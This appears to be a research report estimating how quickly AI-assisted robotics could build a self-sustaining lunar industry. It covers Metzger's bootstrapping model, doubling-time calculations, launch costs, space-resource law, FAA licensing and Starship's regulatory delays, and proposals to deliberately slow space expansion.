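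The microbe experiment showed an effect of weightlessness that would have been hard to predict. In the samples without microbes, 29.5% of the palladium dissolved on Earth but only 2.2% in orbit, while 1.8 times as much platinum dissolved in orbit as on Earth. Santomartino and colleagues suggest that weaker mixing of the liquid may have let dissolved metal build up around the rock, but they note that this would not explain why only some elements changed. The exact figures are uncertain because only 12 samples were in orbit. Even so, someone who designed a palladium plant from the Earth results alone would have expected about 13 times as much metal as the process yielded in orbit.

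When something breaks far away, engineers often can't find out why. AstroForge, an asteroid-mining company, lost contact with its Odin spacecraft soon after launch in February 2025 and had little data to explain why. Metzger (2016), in *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity*, expects mining robots to break down often, because their designs will be untested on the Moon and mining is rougher work than collecting samples. If no one is there to examine the broken robots, he warns, their replacements might fail in the same way several times before anyone finds the cause.

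### What AI can speed up, and robots in late 2026

AI could shorten most of the work before and after a trial. Santomartino and colleagues loaded their samples in the autumn of 2020, ran the experiment from 20 December to 8 January, and published the results in January 2026. AI could perhaps have cut the five years after the flight to weeks, but the samples would still have had to wait for a rocket and the microbes would still have needed 19 days.

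Better simulations would reduce the number of trials. Engineers already train virtual robots on virtual moons, but the simulators are least accurate where a tool cuts into soil, which matters most for mining. Li and colleagues propose feeding measurements from ground tests and real missions back into the simulators. Data from the first few excavators on the Moon would then improve every later design. AI could also make trials more informative by designing ten different drills for one landing, instead of testing one design at a time. That would cost more, but cheap robots and large rockets would make it affordable.

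AI could also save a lot of time in controlling robots remotely. NASA's Opportunity rover covered about 45 kilometres in almost 15 years on Mars, or roughly eight metres a day, partly because it had to wait for instructions. Radio signals take 4 to 24 minutes to reach Mars, but only 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon. An AI in a data centre on Earth could therefore supervise lunar robots almost continuously, and the robots would need only enough onboard computing power for quick reactions.

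The robots are less advanced than the AI that might direct them. Tianwen-2 matched the spin of its asteroid and descended from 30 metres under its own control, but only after its team had studied the asteroid for about five months. According to an August 2026 survey by Li and colleagues, space robots still depend heavily on people on the ground. They can map terrain and avoid obstacles fairly reliably, but they have much more trouble judging how hard a rock is or adjusting when a tool slips. People on Earth still do most of the geology.

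Robots on Earth have more practice, though mostly at narrow tasks. In 2025, the robot maker Figure said that its humanoid robots had loaded over 90,000 metal parts at a BMW factory in about 1,250 hours of running time. They worked indoors on one repeated task, with technicians nearby. The forearm was the part that broke most often. A lunar robot that worked 70% of the time would reach 1,250 hours in about ten weeks.

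Robot hands also need data that companies are still collecting. In *Import AI 480* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark describes a thin glove, built by researchers at Meta, that records finger positions and forces while a person handles objects, since the fingers are often hidden from cameras. Such data is expensive, as Davidson and Hadshar note, but once it has been collected, every robot can use it.

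### A plan that starts with 12 tonnes

Researchers at NASA's Kennedy Space Center made the most detailed estimate of how quickly a lunar industry could build itself. *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) proposes landing 12 to 41 tonnes of equipment on the Moon over about 20 years and using it to make more equipment from local materials, a process called bootstrapping. Unlike the machines in NASA's 1980 lunar factory design, the first machines can't copy themselves, and each generation builds a more capable one.

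The first set weighs about 7.7 tonnes and has five small excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine that makes solar cells, eight 3D printers, three humanoid robots, and a power station. Each hour, they turn about 20 kilograms of soil into 4 kilograms of parts. The 10 tonnes of soil that IPEx might dig would last this set about three weeks. Local alloys would be weak at first, so the second generation, built on the Moon, would have to be 2.5 times as heavy as the machines from Earth to do the same job.

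| Generation | New products | Source of electronics | Control of the robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gases, water, crude alloys, ceramics, solar cells | Complete machines from Earth | People, mostly from Earth |
| 2 | Plastics, rubber, a few simple components | Electronics boxes from Earth | People on Earth |
| 3 | More chemicals, simple fabrics, circuit boards | 90% local, with chips from Earth | People, with tests of autonomy |
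| 4 | Advanced materials, machines for making chips | 95% local | Close supervision |
| 5 | Chips and robots | 99% local | Loose supervision |
| 6 | Everything the industry needs | All local | Almost none |

In the main version of the model, a new generation begins every two years. If the factories run at full speed, they need 41 tonnes from Earth and end with up to 40,000 tonnes of equipment and 100,000 robots. If they run at half speed, which leaves time for experiments and slow assembly, they need 12 tonnes but end with 156 tonnes and 60 robots, about eight years behind the faster version. In a later summary, Metzger gives 100,000 tonnes instead of 40,000, perhaps because he confused it with the number of robots.

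Metzger and colleagues wrote the plan to persuade people that a lunar industry was affordable, and they call their assessment very rough. The plan assumes steady progress in robotics but not transformative AI. By the end of it, the robots need only be able to learn from trial and error. The roboticist Hans Moravec called this the "mouse" level and expected robots to reach it by 2030. He expected robots with human-level reasoning in 2050. AI has not developed in that order, since models can already prove famous theorems while robots still have trouble with unfamiliar objects.

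In Metzger's later paper, even this optimistic plan needs two to four decades for bootstrapping, assuming steady funding. A stage of small, self-supporting projects comes first and lasts "until leaders are convinced". Metzger considers persuasion a bigger obstacle than technology or cost. Ten years after the paper, no government has started the main programme.

### Production rates, repair and chips

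The model is very sensitive to how fast the printers work. The main version assumes 0.5 kilograms an hour for each printer, which Metzger and colleagues acknowledge is high. Commercial printers at the time managed 0.10 to 0.15 kilograms an hour. At those speeds a generation could take as long as ten years to build the next, and six generations might take 60 years. Metzger and colleagues expected casting metal in printed moulds to raise the rate to 1 kilogram an hour. Faster printers now exist on Earth, but a faster printer helps only if it isn't correspondingly heavier, because the lunar factories have to make the printers too.

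Sunlight matters nearly as much. The main version assumes that solar panels on a high ridge near a pole supply enough power for the factories to run 70% of the time. If they run only 40% of the time, the figure for a site nearer the equator, the final industry is less than a tenth as large. The estimate of 100 good days a year for Chang'e 7 suggests that excellent sites are scarce, though it measures something slightly different.

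Repair is probably the weakest part of the plan. Metzger and colleagues don't model breakdowns in detail. They retire most equipment after one generation and assume that old machines can fill in for new ones that fail. They do test slower robots, and find that if assembly takes three times as long, either the mass from Earth doubles to about 83 tonnes or the programme takes six to eight years longer. Metzger later wrote that without people on the Moon to make repairs, the model might prove "far too simplistic", so he would build the industry beside a crewed outpost. China hopes to begin building a Moon base in 2031, and NASA plans to establish one by 2036, according to Kovac.

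Transformative AI could solve this problem by making robots that diagnose and repair one another. This would remove the need for an outpost and for the large staff on Earth that Metzger and colleagues expected would operate the early robots. Machines would still need spare parts, but AI could redesign them to use more of the same parts.

The most advanced machines for printing computer chips weigh about 150 tonnes each, nearly four times the mass that Metzger and colleagues' whole plan sends to the Moon, and they depend on thousands of suppliers. Metzger and colleagues would use much cruder chips. They argue that the industry must make its own chips, because imports would otherwise grow as fast as the industry.

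Cheaper launches weaken that argument. Electronics make up about 5% of the first set's mass, so a 40,000-tonne industry would contain about 2,000 tonnes of them. Landing a tonne on the Moon means launching about four tonnes to low orbit, so importing all the electronics would take about 8,000 tonnes of launches, two and a half times what the world now launches in a year. That is manageable over a decade. An industry of a billion tonnes would need 50 million tonnes of electronics, which would be very difficult to import. But most of that mass is wiring, boards and casings, which are much easier to make than chips. If chips were 1% of the electronics by mass, importing them would take about 2 million tonnes of launches. A long wait for lunar chip factories would therefore slow growth only once the industry was very large.

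### Whether it is now cheap to start

In the same newsletter, Clark argues that starting a self-sustaining space economy is cheaper than people think. He estimates that SpaceX's Starship, refuelled in orbit, could deliver the 12 to 41 tonnes from Metzger and colleagues for between $1.5 billion and $4.2 billion at list prices, or roughly $100–125 million a tonne. The $4.2 billion is about a third of one year's private investment in space.

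Clark's figures cover only transport, and nobody has built the equipment that would be sent. Metzger crudely estimated the equipment's cost by assuming that lunar machinery would cost as much per tonne as the International Space Station. This gave $17–60 billion, at least eleven times Clark's transport cost. He thinks the real figure would be much lower, because factory robots don't need to meet safety standards for astronauts and many would be copies of one another. But he would add a crewed outpost, for which he cites an estimate of $88 billion over 16 years. Spread over decades, the outpost and factories together would take less than 30% of the civil space budgets of the countries that run the station.

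Starship also has not landed on the Moon yet. Clark's argument is still a good reply to anyone who thinks scarce capital alone will prevent space industry from starting. A few large AI companies, or one determined government, could pay for everything in Metzger's estimate.

Cheap transport might also speed up the plan. Metzger and colleagues start with primitive machines because launching a complete factory seemed too expensive, so their schedule is some decades longer in order to save weight. At about $100 million a tonne, landing 1,000 tonnes would cost around $100 billion. Starting with 1,000 tonnes instead of 41 would save between four and five doublings, and the extra mass could include spare parts, heavier tools and several competing designs.

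### From decades to centuries

A mass of 40,000 tonnes is about what four Eiffel Towers weigh, so the end of bootstrapping is still far from large-scale space industry. Suppose the target is a billion tonnes of equipment, roughly half the weight of the steel that the world makes in a year. Growing from a mass *M*₀ to a mass *M* takes

*d* × log₂(*M*/*M*₀)

years, where *d* is the doubling time. From 40,000 tonnes to a billion is about 14.6 doublings, and from 156 tonnes it is about 22.6.

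| Doubling time | Comparable case | Years from 40,000 tonnes | Years from 156 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.6 months | Metzger and colleagues, after bootstrapping | 9 | 14 |
| 1 year | Davidson and Hadshar's first robot factories | 15 | 23 |
| 2 years | One doubling per lunar generation | 29 | 45 |
| 5 years | Slightly faster than the world's stock of robots last doubled | 73 | 113 |
| 20 years | US economy in economists' median forecast with rapid AI progress | 292 | 452 |

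The target matters much less than the doubling time. If each tonne of equipment produced $10,000 of goods a year, 115 million tonnes would produce 1% of today's world output. That lower target would remove about three doublings, cutting the wait at a 20-year doubling time from 292 years to 230.

Metzger and colleagues assume that their industry grows quickly once it can supply itself, tripling every year (doubling every 7.6 months). At that rate, it would use more energy than the United States within 11 years of the fifth generation. Their plan therefore supports a lag of two to four decades for bootstrapping plus about a decade of growth, not a lag of centuries.

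A simple calculation shows what could make the doubling time longer. If each tonne of equipment makes *p* tonnes of new equipment a year and lasts *L* years, the industry grows each year by a fraction

*g* = *p* − 1/*L*.

The table applies this to the first set of machines. It leaves out weak alloys, assembly time and imports, so the results are rough.

| Printer speed (kg/hour) | Share of time with power | Equipment life | Tonnes made per tonne per year | Doubling time |
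|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 70% | 2 years | 3.2 | 6 months |
| 0.1 | 70% | 10 years | 0.64 | 1.6 years |
| 0.1 | 70% | 2 years | 0.64 | 5.4 years |
| 0.1 | 40% | 2 years | 0.36 | Never, because the industry shrinks |

Durability matters a lot when production is slow, and it is hard to test quickly. If the printers are slow, engineers might not know for years whether the industry they had built would double every 19 months or take more than five years to double.

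Engineering alone can't easily explain a 20-year doubling time. If equipment lasted two years, each tonne would have to make about 0.535 tonnes of new equipment a year, just above the 0.5 needed to replace what wears out. A 10% improvement in output would then cut the doubling time to about eight years. Production and wear are unlikely to stay so closely balanced for three centuries while AI improves the machines. A lack of customers would more plausibly explain such slow growth, since nobody would keep building factories whose products they couldn't use or sell.

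An industry that could never replace its own equipment might also grow slowly, because it would depend on shipments from Earth. If its equipment grew at 13.3% a year, the average growth in launched payload since 2010, it would double every five and a half years and take about 125 years to grow from 156 tonnes to a billion. This is the most plausible engineering reason for a lag of more than a century. It requires robots to remain unable to do repairs and manufacturing on the Moon long after they can do both on Earth, and rocket production to keep its present pace even after machines can build rockets.

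## Law, licensing and rights to space resources

A company with cheap rockets and reliable robots would still need a government licence to launch them. It would also find it harder to raise money if investors weren't sure it could legally sell what it mined.

### Who owns what a company mines

The basic law is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which all the main spacefaring countries have joined. It bars countries from claiming territory on the Moon or any other body in space. It also makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space and requires them to authorise and supervise those companies. The treaty has no rules specifically about mining, so lawyers disagree about whether a company that takes ice from the Moon is using the Moon, which the treaty allows, or appropriating part of it.

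Several governments have passed laws that let their own companies recover space resources. The United States passed one in 2015 that supports its citizens' right to recover these resources but disclaims sovereignty over the places they come from (Riordan, Machoň and Kozák Csajková, 2026, *Space Diplomacy Toward a Legal Regime for Space Resource Activities*). Luxembourg followed in 2017, before it had a space agency, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan have since passed similar laws. In 2020 the United States and its partners announced the Artemis Accords, a non-binding agreement which holds that mining can comply with the treaty. More than 50 countries have signed it, but China and Russia have not.

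Talks at the United Nations have moved much more slowly. The UN's legal subcommittee on outer space first put space resources on its agenda in 2017 and approved a working group in 2021. In October 2025, members still had no common understanding on whether extraction counts as national appropriation, according to Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025). The working group published a consolidated draft of its principles in September 2026. The draft selects, merges or drops many of the earlier alternatives, but countries can still change it (Ünüvar, *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS*, 2026). The subcommittee meets again in April 2027. Under the work plan in UNOOSA's *Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities*, the working group should finish in 2027, and the General Assembly may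 then adopt the principles.

Ten years of discussion will therefore have produced, at best, a set of non-binding principles. If the talks fail, companies can keep relying on the national laws. An earlier attempt at binding rules, the Moon Agreement of 1979, called for an international system to govern mining. Fewer than 20 countries belong to the agreement, and the United States, China and Russia are not among them.

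### Investment and crowded orbits

Economists have long argued that people use resources more efficiently when property rights are clear, and Corrado and colleagues note that the treaty makes such rights hard to establish in space. National laws let a company own ice once it has dug it up, but not the deposit. If a company spends a billion dollars finding the best ice on the Moon, a rival can land nearby and start digging. The Artemis Accords provide for "safety zones" around operations, but countries that haven't signed have not agreed to respect them. Without secure rights to a deposit, companies have less incentive to prospect, especially near the lunar poles, where good sites are scarce.

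Suppose investors see a 5% chance each year that they will lose their project to a court ruling, a new treaty or a rival. If they require a return of 5% a year, a payoff after 15 years has to be 4.5 times the outlay, compared with 2.1 times if their rights were secure. For a payoff after three years, the risk raises the multiple only from 1.16 to 1.35. Unclear law would therefore deter investors less if advanced AI shortened projects.

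Mining can also begin without clear title. Californian miners dug for gold on federal land from 1848 under rules they made themselves, and Congress did not formally recognise such claims until 1866. But a miner in 1848 needed little more than a pan and a shovel, so he risked far less than an investor in a lunar mine would.

In orbit, weak property rights cause overuse. Each new satellite slightly raises the risk of collision for all the others, but its owner bears only a small part of that cost. Suppose a satellite costs *F* and earns *π* a year, investors require a return of *r*, and the yearly chance of losing a satellite is *aS*, where *S* is the number in orbit. Companies keep launching until

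*π* = (*r* + *aS*)*F*.

Suppose a $1 million satellite earns $250,000 a year, investors require a 10% return, and every thousand satellites add one percentage point to the yearly risk of loss. Companies will then launch 15,000 satellites, at which point none of them earns more than the required 10%. The industry's total profit is highest at exactly half that number, in this case 7,500 satellites, which would together earn about $560 million a year above the required return. An annual fee of $75,000 per satellite would bring the number down to 7,500. Corrado and colleagues cite a 2020 paper which estimates that such fees could more than quadruple the value of the space industry.

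Insecure claims to lunar ice would lengthen the lag between advanced AI and large-scale space industry by delaying mining. Free access to orbit would shorten it at first, because it encourages companies to launch too much too early. Overuse of orbit would cause delay later, if debris made some orbits too dangerous. A company that owned most of the satellites would have more reason to prevent this, because it would bear most of the losses.

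### From application to flight

An American company that wanted to mine the Moon would need several approvals.

| Subject | Who decides | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Launch and re-entry | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Injuries on the ground, national security |
| Environment | FAA, with wildlife and other agencies | Effects around the launch site |
| Radio spectrum | Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Interference with other users |
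| Debris | Mainly the FCC, for commercial satellites | Collisions and disposal |
| Planetary protection | FAA, with advice from NASA | Carrying microbes to or from other worlds |
| Nuclear power | FAA, with other agencies | Release of radioactive material in an accident |
| The mining itself | No agency clearly has authority | Unsettled |

The environmental review comes before the launch licence, and according to the FAA, completing it does not guarantee a licence. A mission like one the agency has already assessed may qualify for an exemption, but a new kind of mission usually needs a longer study. These studies seldom show serious harm. GAO's *Commercial Space Transportation* reports that the FAA found the effects of current launches not significant overall.

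Debris rules have not all become stricter. In 2022 the FCC adopted a rule requiring satellites in low orbit to come down within five years of finishing their missions. The FAA proposed a 25-year limit for the upper stages of rockets but withdrew it in January 2026, according to PRIA's *FAA Pulls Plug on Rocket Trash Rule*.

Planetary protection would slow industry on Mars much more than on the Moon. International guidelines strictly limit microbes aboard Mars landers because Mars might support life, whereas most lunar missions need little more than documentation. Nuclear power matters on the Moon away from the poles because night there lasts about two weeks. A 2019 US presidential memorandum sorted nuclear launches into three tiers by hazard and made approval more demanding for the higher tiers. A reactor that first starts up in space is easier to approve because its fresh uranium fuel is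 only mildly radioactive at launch.

The gap in the last row could help or hinder space companies. Morgan Lewis' *FAA and FCC Actions Signal Narrower Reviews for Commercial Space Activities* (2026) describes the FCC's approval of a satellite designed to reflect sunlight onto Earth. People objected that it might harm astronomy, wildlife and aviation, but the FCC decided that many of these concerns were outside its authority. A mining company might also benefit if no agency had the power to refuse it, but investors could hesitate to fund a mine that no agency had clearly approved. The Commerce Department is setting up a pilot programme in which a single application covers the review of novel missions, although companies may still need separate FAA and FCC licences.

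Safety rules will matter more as flights become common. The FAA allows an expected 1 casualty per 10,000 operations, according to *U.S. Space Dominance* (Inman, Baumgaertner and colleagues, 2026). The agency authorised a record 204 operations in the 2025 financial year. At that rate, if every operation only just met the limit, the public would suffer one casualty about every 49 years on average. At 10,000 flights a year, it would suffer one every year, and the government might well tighten the limit.

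Airspace could become a problem sooner. Truthout's *Trump Executive Order Looks to Cut Environmental Regulations That Musk Opposes* reports that, according to FAA documents, one Starship launch in May 2025 could disrupt up to 175 airline flights. Sending a million tonnes a year to orbit would take about 24 such launches a day, so most would probably have to leave from remote sites or platforms at sea.

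### How much regulators delayed Starship

Regulatory delay is hard to separate from engineering delay, as SpaceX's Starship shows. The FAA planned to finish its environmental review of the Texas launch site by the end of 2021 but finished it on 13 June 2022. SpaceX then took almost eight months to fire most of the booster's engines together for the first time, on 9 February 2023. The FAA issued a licence on 14 April, and Starship flew six days later. The late review therefore probably caused little delay, although SpaceX might have worked faster if it had already had permission.

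Regulators caused more of the delay before two later flights.

| Flight | Days since the previous flight | Days after SpaceX said it was ready |
|---|---|---|
| Second, 18 November 2023 | 212 | 74 |
| Fifth, 13 October 2024 | 129 | about 67 |
| Both | 341 | about 141 |

By these figures, SpaceX spent about 41% of the time waiting for approval. That is probably an overestimate, because SpaceX decided when to call itself ready and had an interest in blaming regulators. The first flight also wrecked the launch pad and scattered debris, so SpaceX's own design choices partly caused the long review that followed. Before the fifth flight, the FAA pointed out that SpaceX had changed the rocket and its flight plan, and had submitted new environmental information in mid-August.

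In May 2025 the FAA raised its annual limit on Starship launches in Texas from 5 to 25. Since then, engineering has limited launches more than licensing has. Starship flew only five times in 2025 and four times between January and mid-November 2026.

Transformative AI could make waiting for approval the main cause of delay. Before the second and fifth flights, SpaceX spent about 200 of the 341 days on other work. If AI had done that work ten times faster while approval took just as long, SpaceX would have needed 161 days, and 88% of them would have been spent waiting. AI could also help companies write applications and agencies check them, but some steps have fixed lengths. In medicine, for example, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that American regulators must announce advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead, and that a key meeting on a COVID vaccine took place almost a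 month after the trial results came out.

Delays like Starship's would add up to decades only in an extreme case. If each new design waited about 70 days for approval, 20 designs in succession would add about four years of delay, and more than 100 would be needed to add 20 years. A company can also fly an approved design repeatedly without a new review, and can seek approval for several designs at once.

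### Looser rules since 2025

The American government has been trying to shorten the licensing process. In August 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Transportation to "eliminate or expedite" environmental reviews of launches. Greenberg Traurig's *Executive Order Aims to Accelerate Commercial Space Development Through Deregulation* (2025) warned that parts of the order might need action by Congress and could take months or years to implement fully. In March 2026 the FAA (2026) replaced four older rules with one that covers all launch and re-entry licensing.

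The largest change, not yet adopted, is the FAA's July 2026 proposal to waive 13 environmental and natural resource laws for many space licences. The conservation lawyers at Earthjustice (2026) argue that the FAA has no legal authority for such a broad waiver, so the rule may end up in court. Scherer (2026), in *Comments to Federal Aviation Administration Regarding Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Actions*, welcomes an end to one of the main reviews but objects to a uniform waiver because it ignores differences in risk between launch sites.

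The FAA has also proposed simpler safety rules, some open for comment until 9 December 2026, according to Jspace News' *FAA proposes three changes to commercial launch safety rules* (2026). Ryan's *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules* (2026) reports that a broader overhaul of licensing should follow in 2027.

Official forecasts of launch activity differ widely. The FAA's *LIFTOFF* (2026) forecasts that operations will rise from 214 in 2026 to 507 in 2036, about 9% a year. A month later, the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, spoke of 10,000 launches and re-entries by 2035, which would require growth of about 48% a year from the 2025 total. Faster licensing may also achieve little if companies can't get a launch pad. According to Inman and colleagues, NASA's inspector general found in June 2026 that the agency's launch infrastructure was dated and generally lacked the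 capacity to meet demand.

### Proposals to slow expansion on purpose

Some researchers want regulation to delay space industry. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, the philosopher William MacAskill suggests delaying widespread extraction and settlement, so that nobody wins lasting dominance in a race for resources before people have decided how to share them. Governments could ban certain uses or require international approval for them. They could also agree on rules that take effect only when, for example, an intelligence explosion starts or the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's.

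A rule that took effect when the space economy reached 1% of world output would hardly affect the lag as defined here, because large-scale space industry would already exist by then. It would mainly slow later expansion, such as building a swarm of solar collectors. The rule would also need to define the space economy carefully. The Space Foundation's total, which uses a broad definition, is already about 0.6% of world output. If that total kept growing by 9.8% a year and the world economy by 3.5%, its share would pass 1% in about nine years, even with no mining in space.

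Waiting for the trigger before negotiating the details would be risky. If space industry doubled every year, it would grow from 1% of the size of today's world economy to the whole of it in less than seven years. Even if the UN working group finishes on time, it will have taken about six years to produce non-binding principles. MacAskill thinks governments aren't discussing such rules seriously because they consider very rapid expansion extremely unlikely within 10 to 30 years. Confidence that space industry will develop slowly may therefore make deliberate restrictions less likely.

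He sees some hope in the fact that factories and power stations are visible. If two countries can watch each other, each can keep its promises for as long as the other does, as in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player would gain by cheating in a single round, but over many rounds the fear of retaliation can keep both honest. This reasoning is weaker for a race to claim the solar system, because a country that gained permanent dominance would have little to fear from retaliation, so inspections would have to catch cheating before it produced a decisive lead.

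Antarctica is an encouraging precedent. Countries agreed in 1991 to ban mining there, and the ban has held since it took effect in 1998. But mining in Antarctica would be very expensive, so countries have given up little by keeping the ban.

### Whether rules alone could cause decades of delay

One willing government can usually undo a delay caused by licensing. American companies need an FAA licence even to launch from abroad, but their foreign rivals don't. A government that feared falling behind those rivals could speed up its own approvals or waive them. Voters who keep data centres out of their towns would also have less reason to oppose a mine on the Moon. Some people would still object, such as astronomers, or rivals who wanted the same sunny ridge, but the mine would affect far fewer people.

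Serious accidents have not stopped spaceflight for long either. The Challenger and Columbia accidents each killed seven astronauts, but NASA resumed Space Shuttle flights 32 months after the first and 29 months after the second. A rocket that fell on a city might lead to a longer ban, particularly if it carried a nuclear reactor. But the ban would delay space industry by decades only if it spread to other countries and lasted through several changes of government.

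The deep seabed is the best example of a longer delay. A 1982 convention put its minerals under an international authority, and by the end of 2025 nobody had mined them commercially. Law was only part of the reason, since metal prices were too low for much of that time to justify the cost. In April 2025 the United States, which never joined the convention, ordered its agencies to speed up permits for seabed mining under American law. A powerful country that wanted the Moon's resources might bypass international rules in the same way.

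Ordinary regulation is therefore likely to add years to the lag, mostly by lengthening delays that also have other causes. A pact to delay space industry deliberately could add decades by itself. It might not need many members at first, because the United States and China carry out most of the world's launches. But both would have to keep to it while advanced AI made breaking it more profitable every year.
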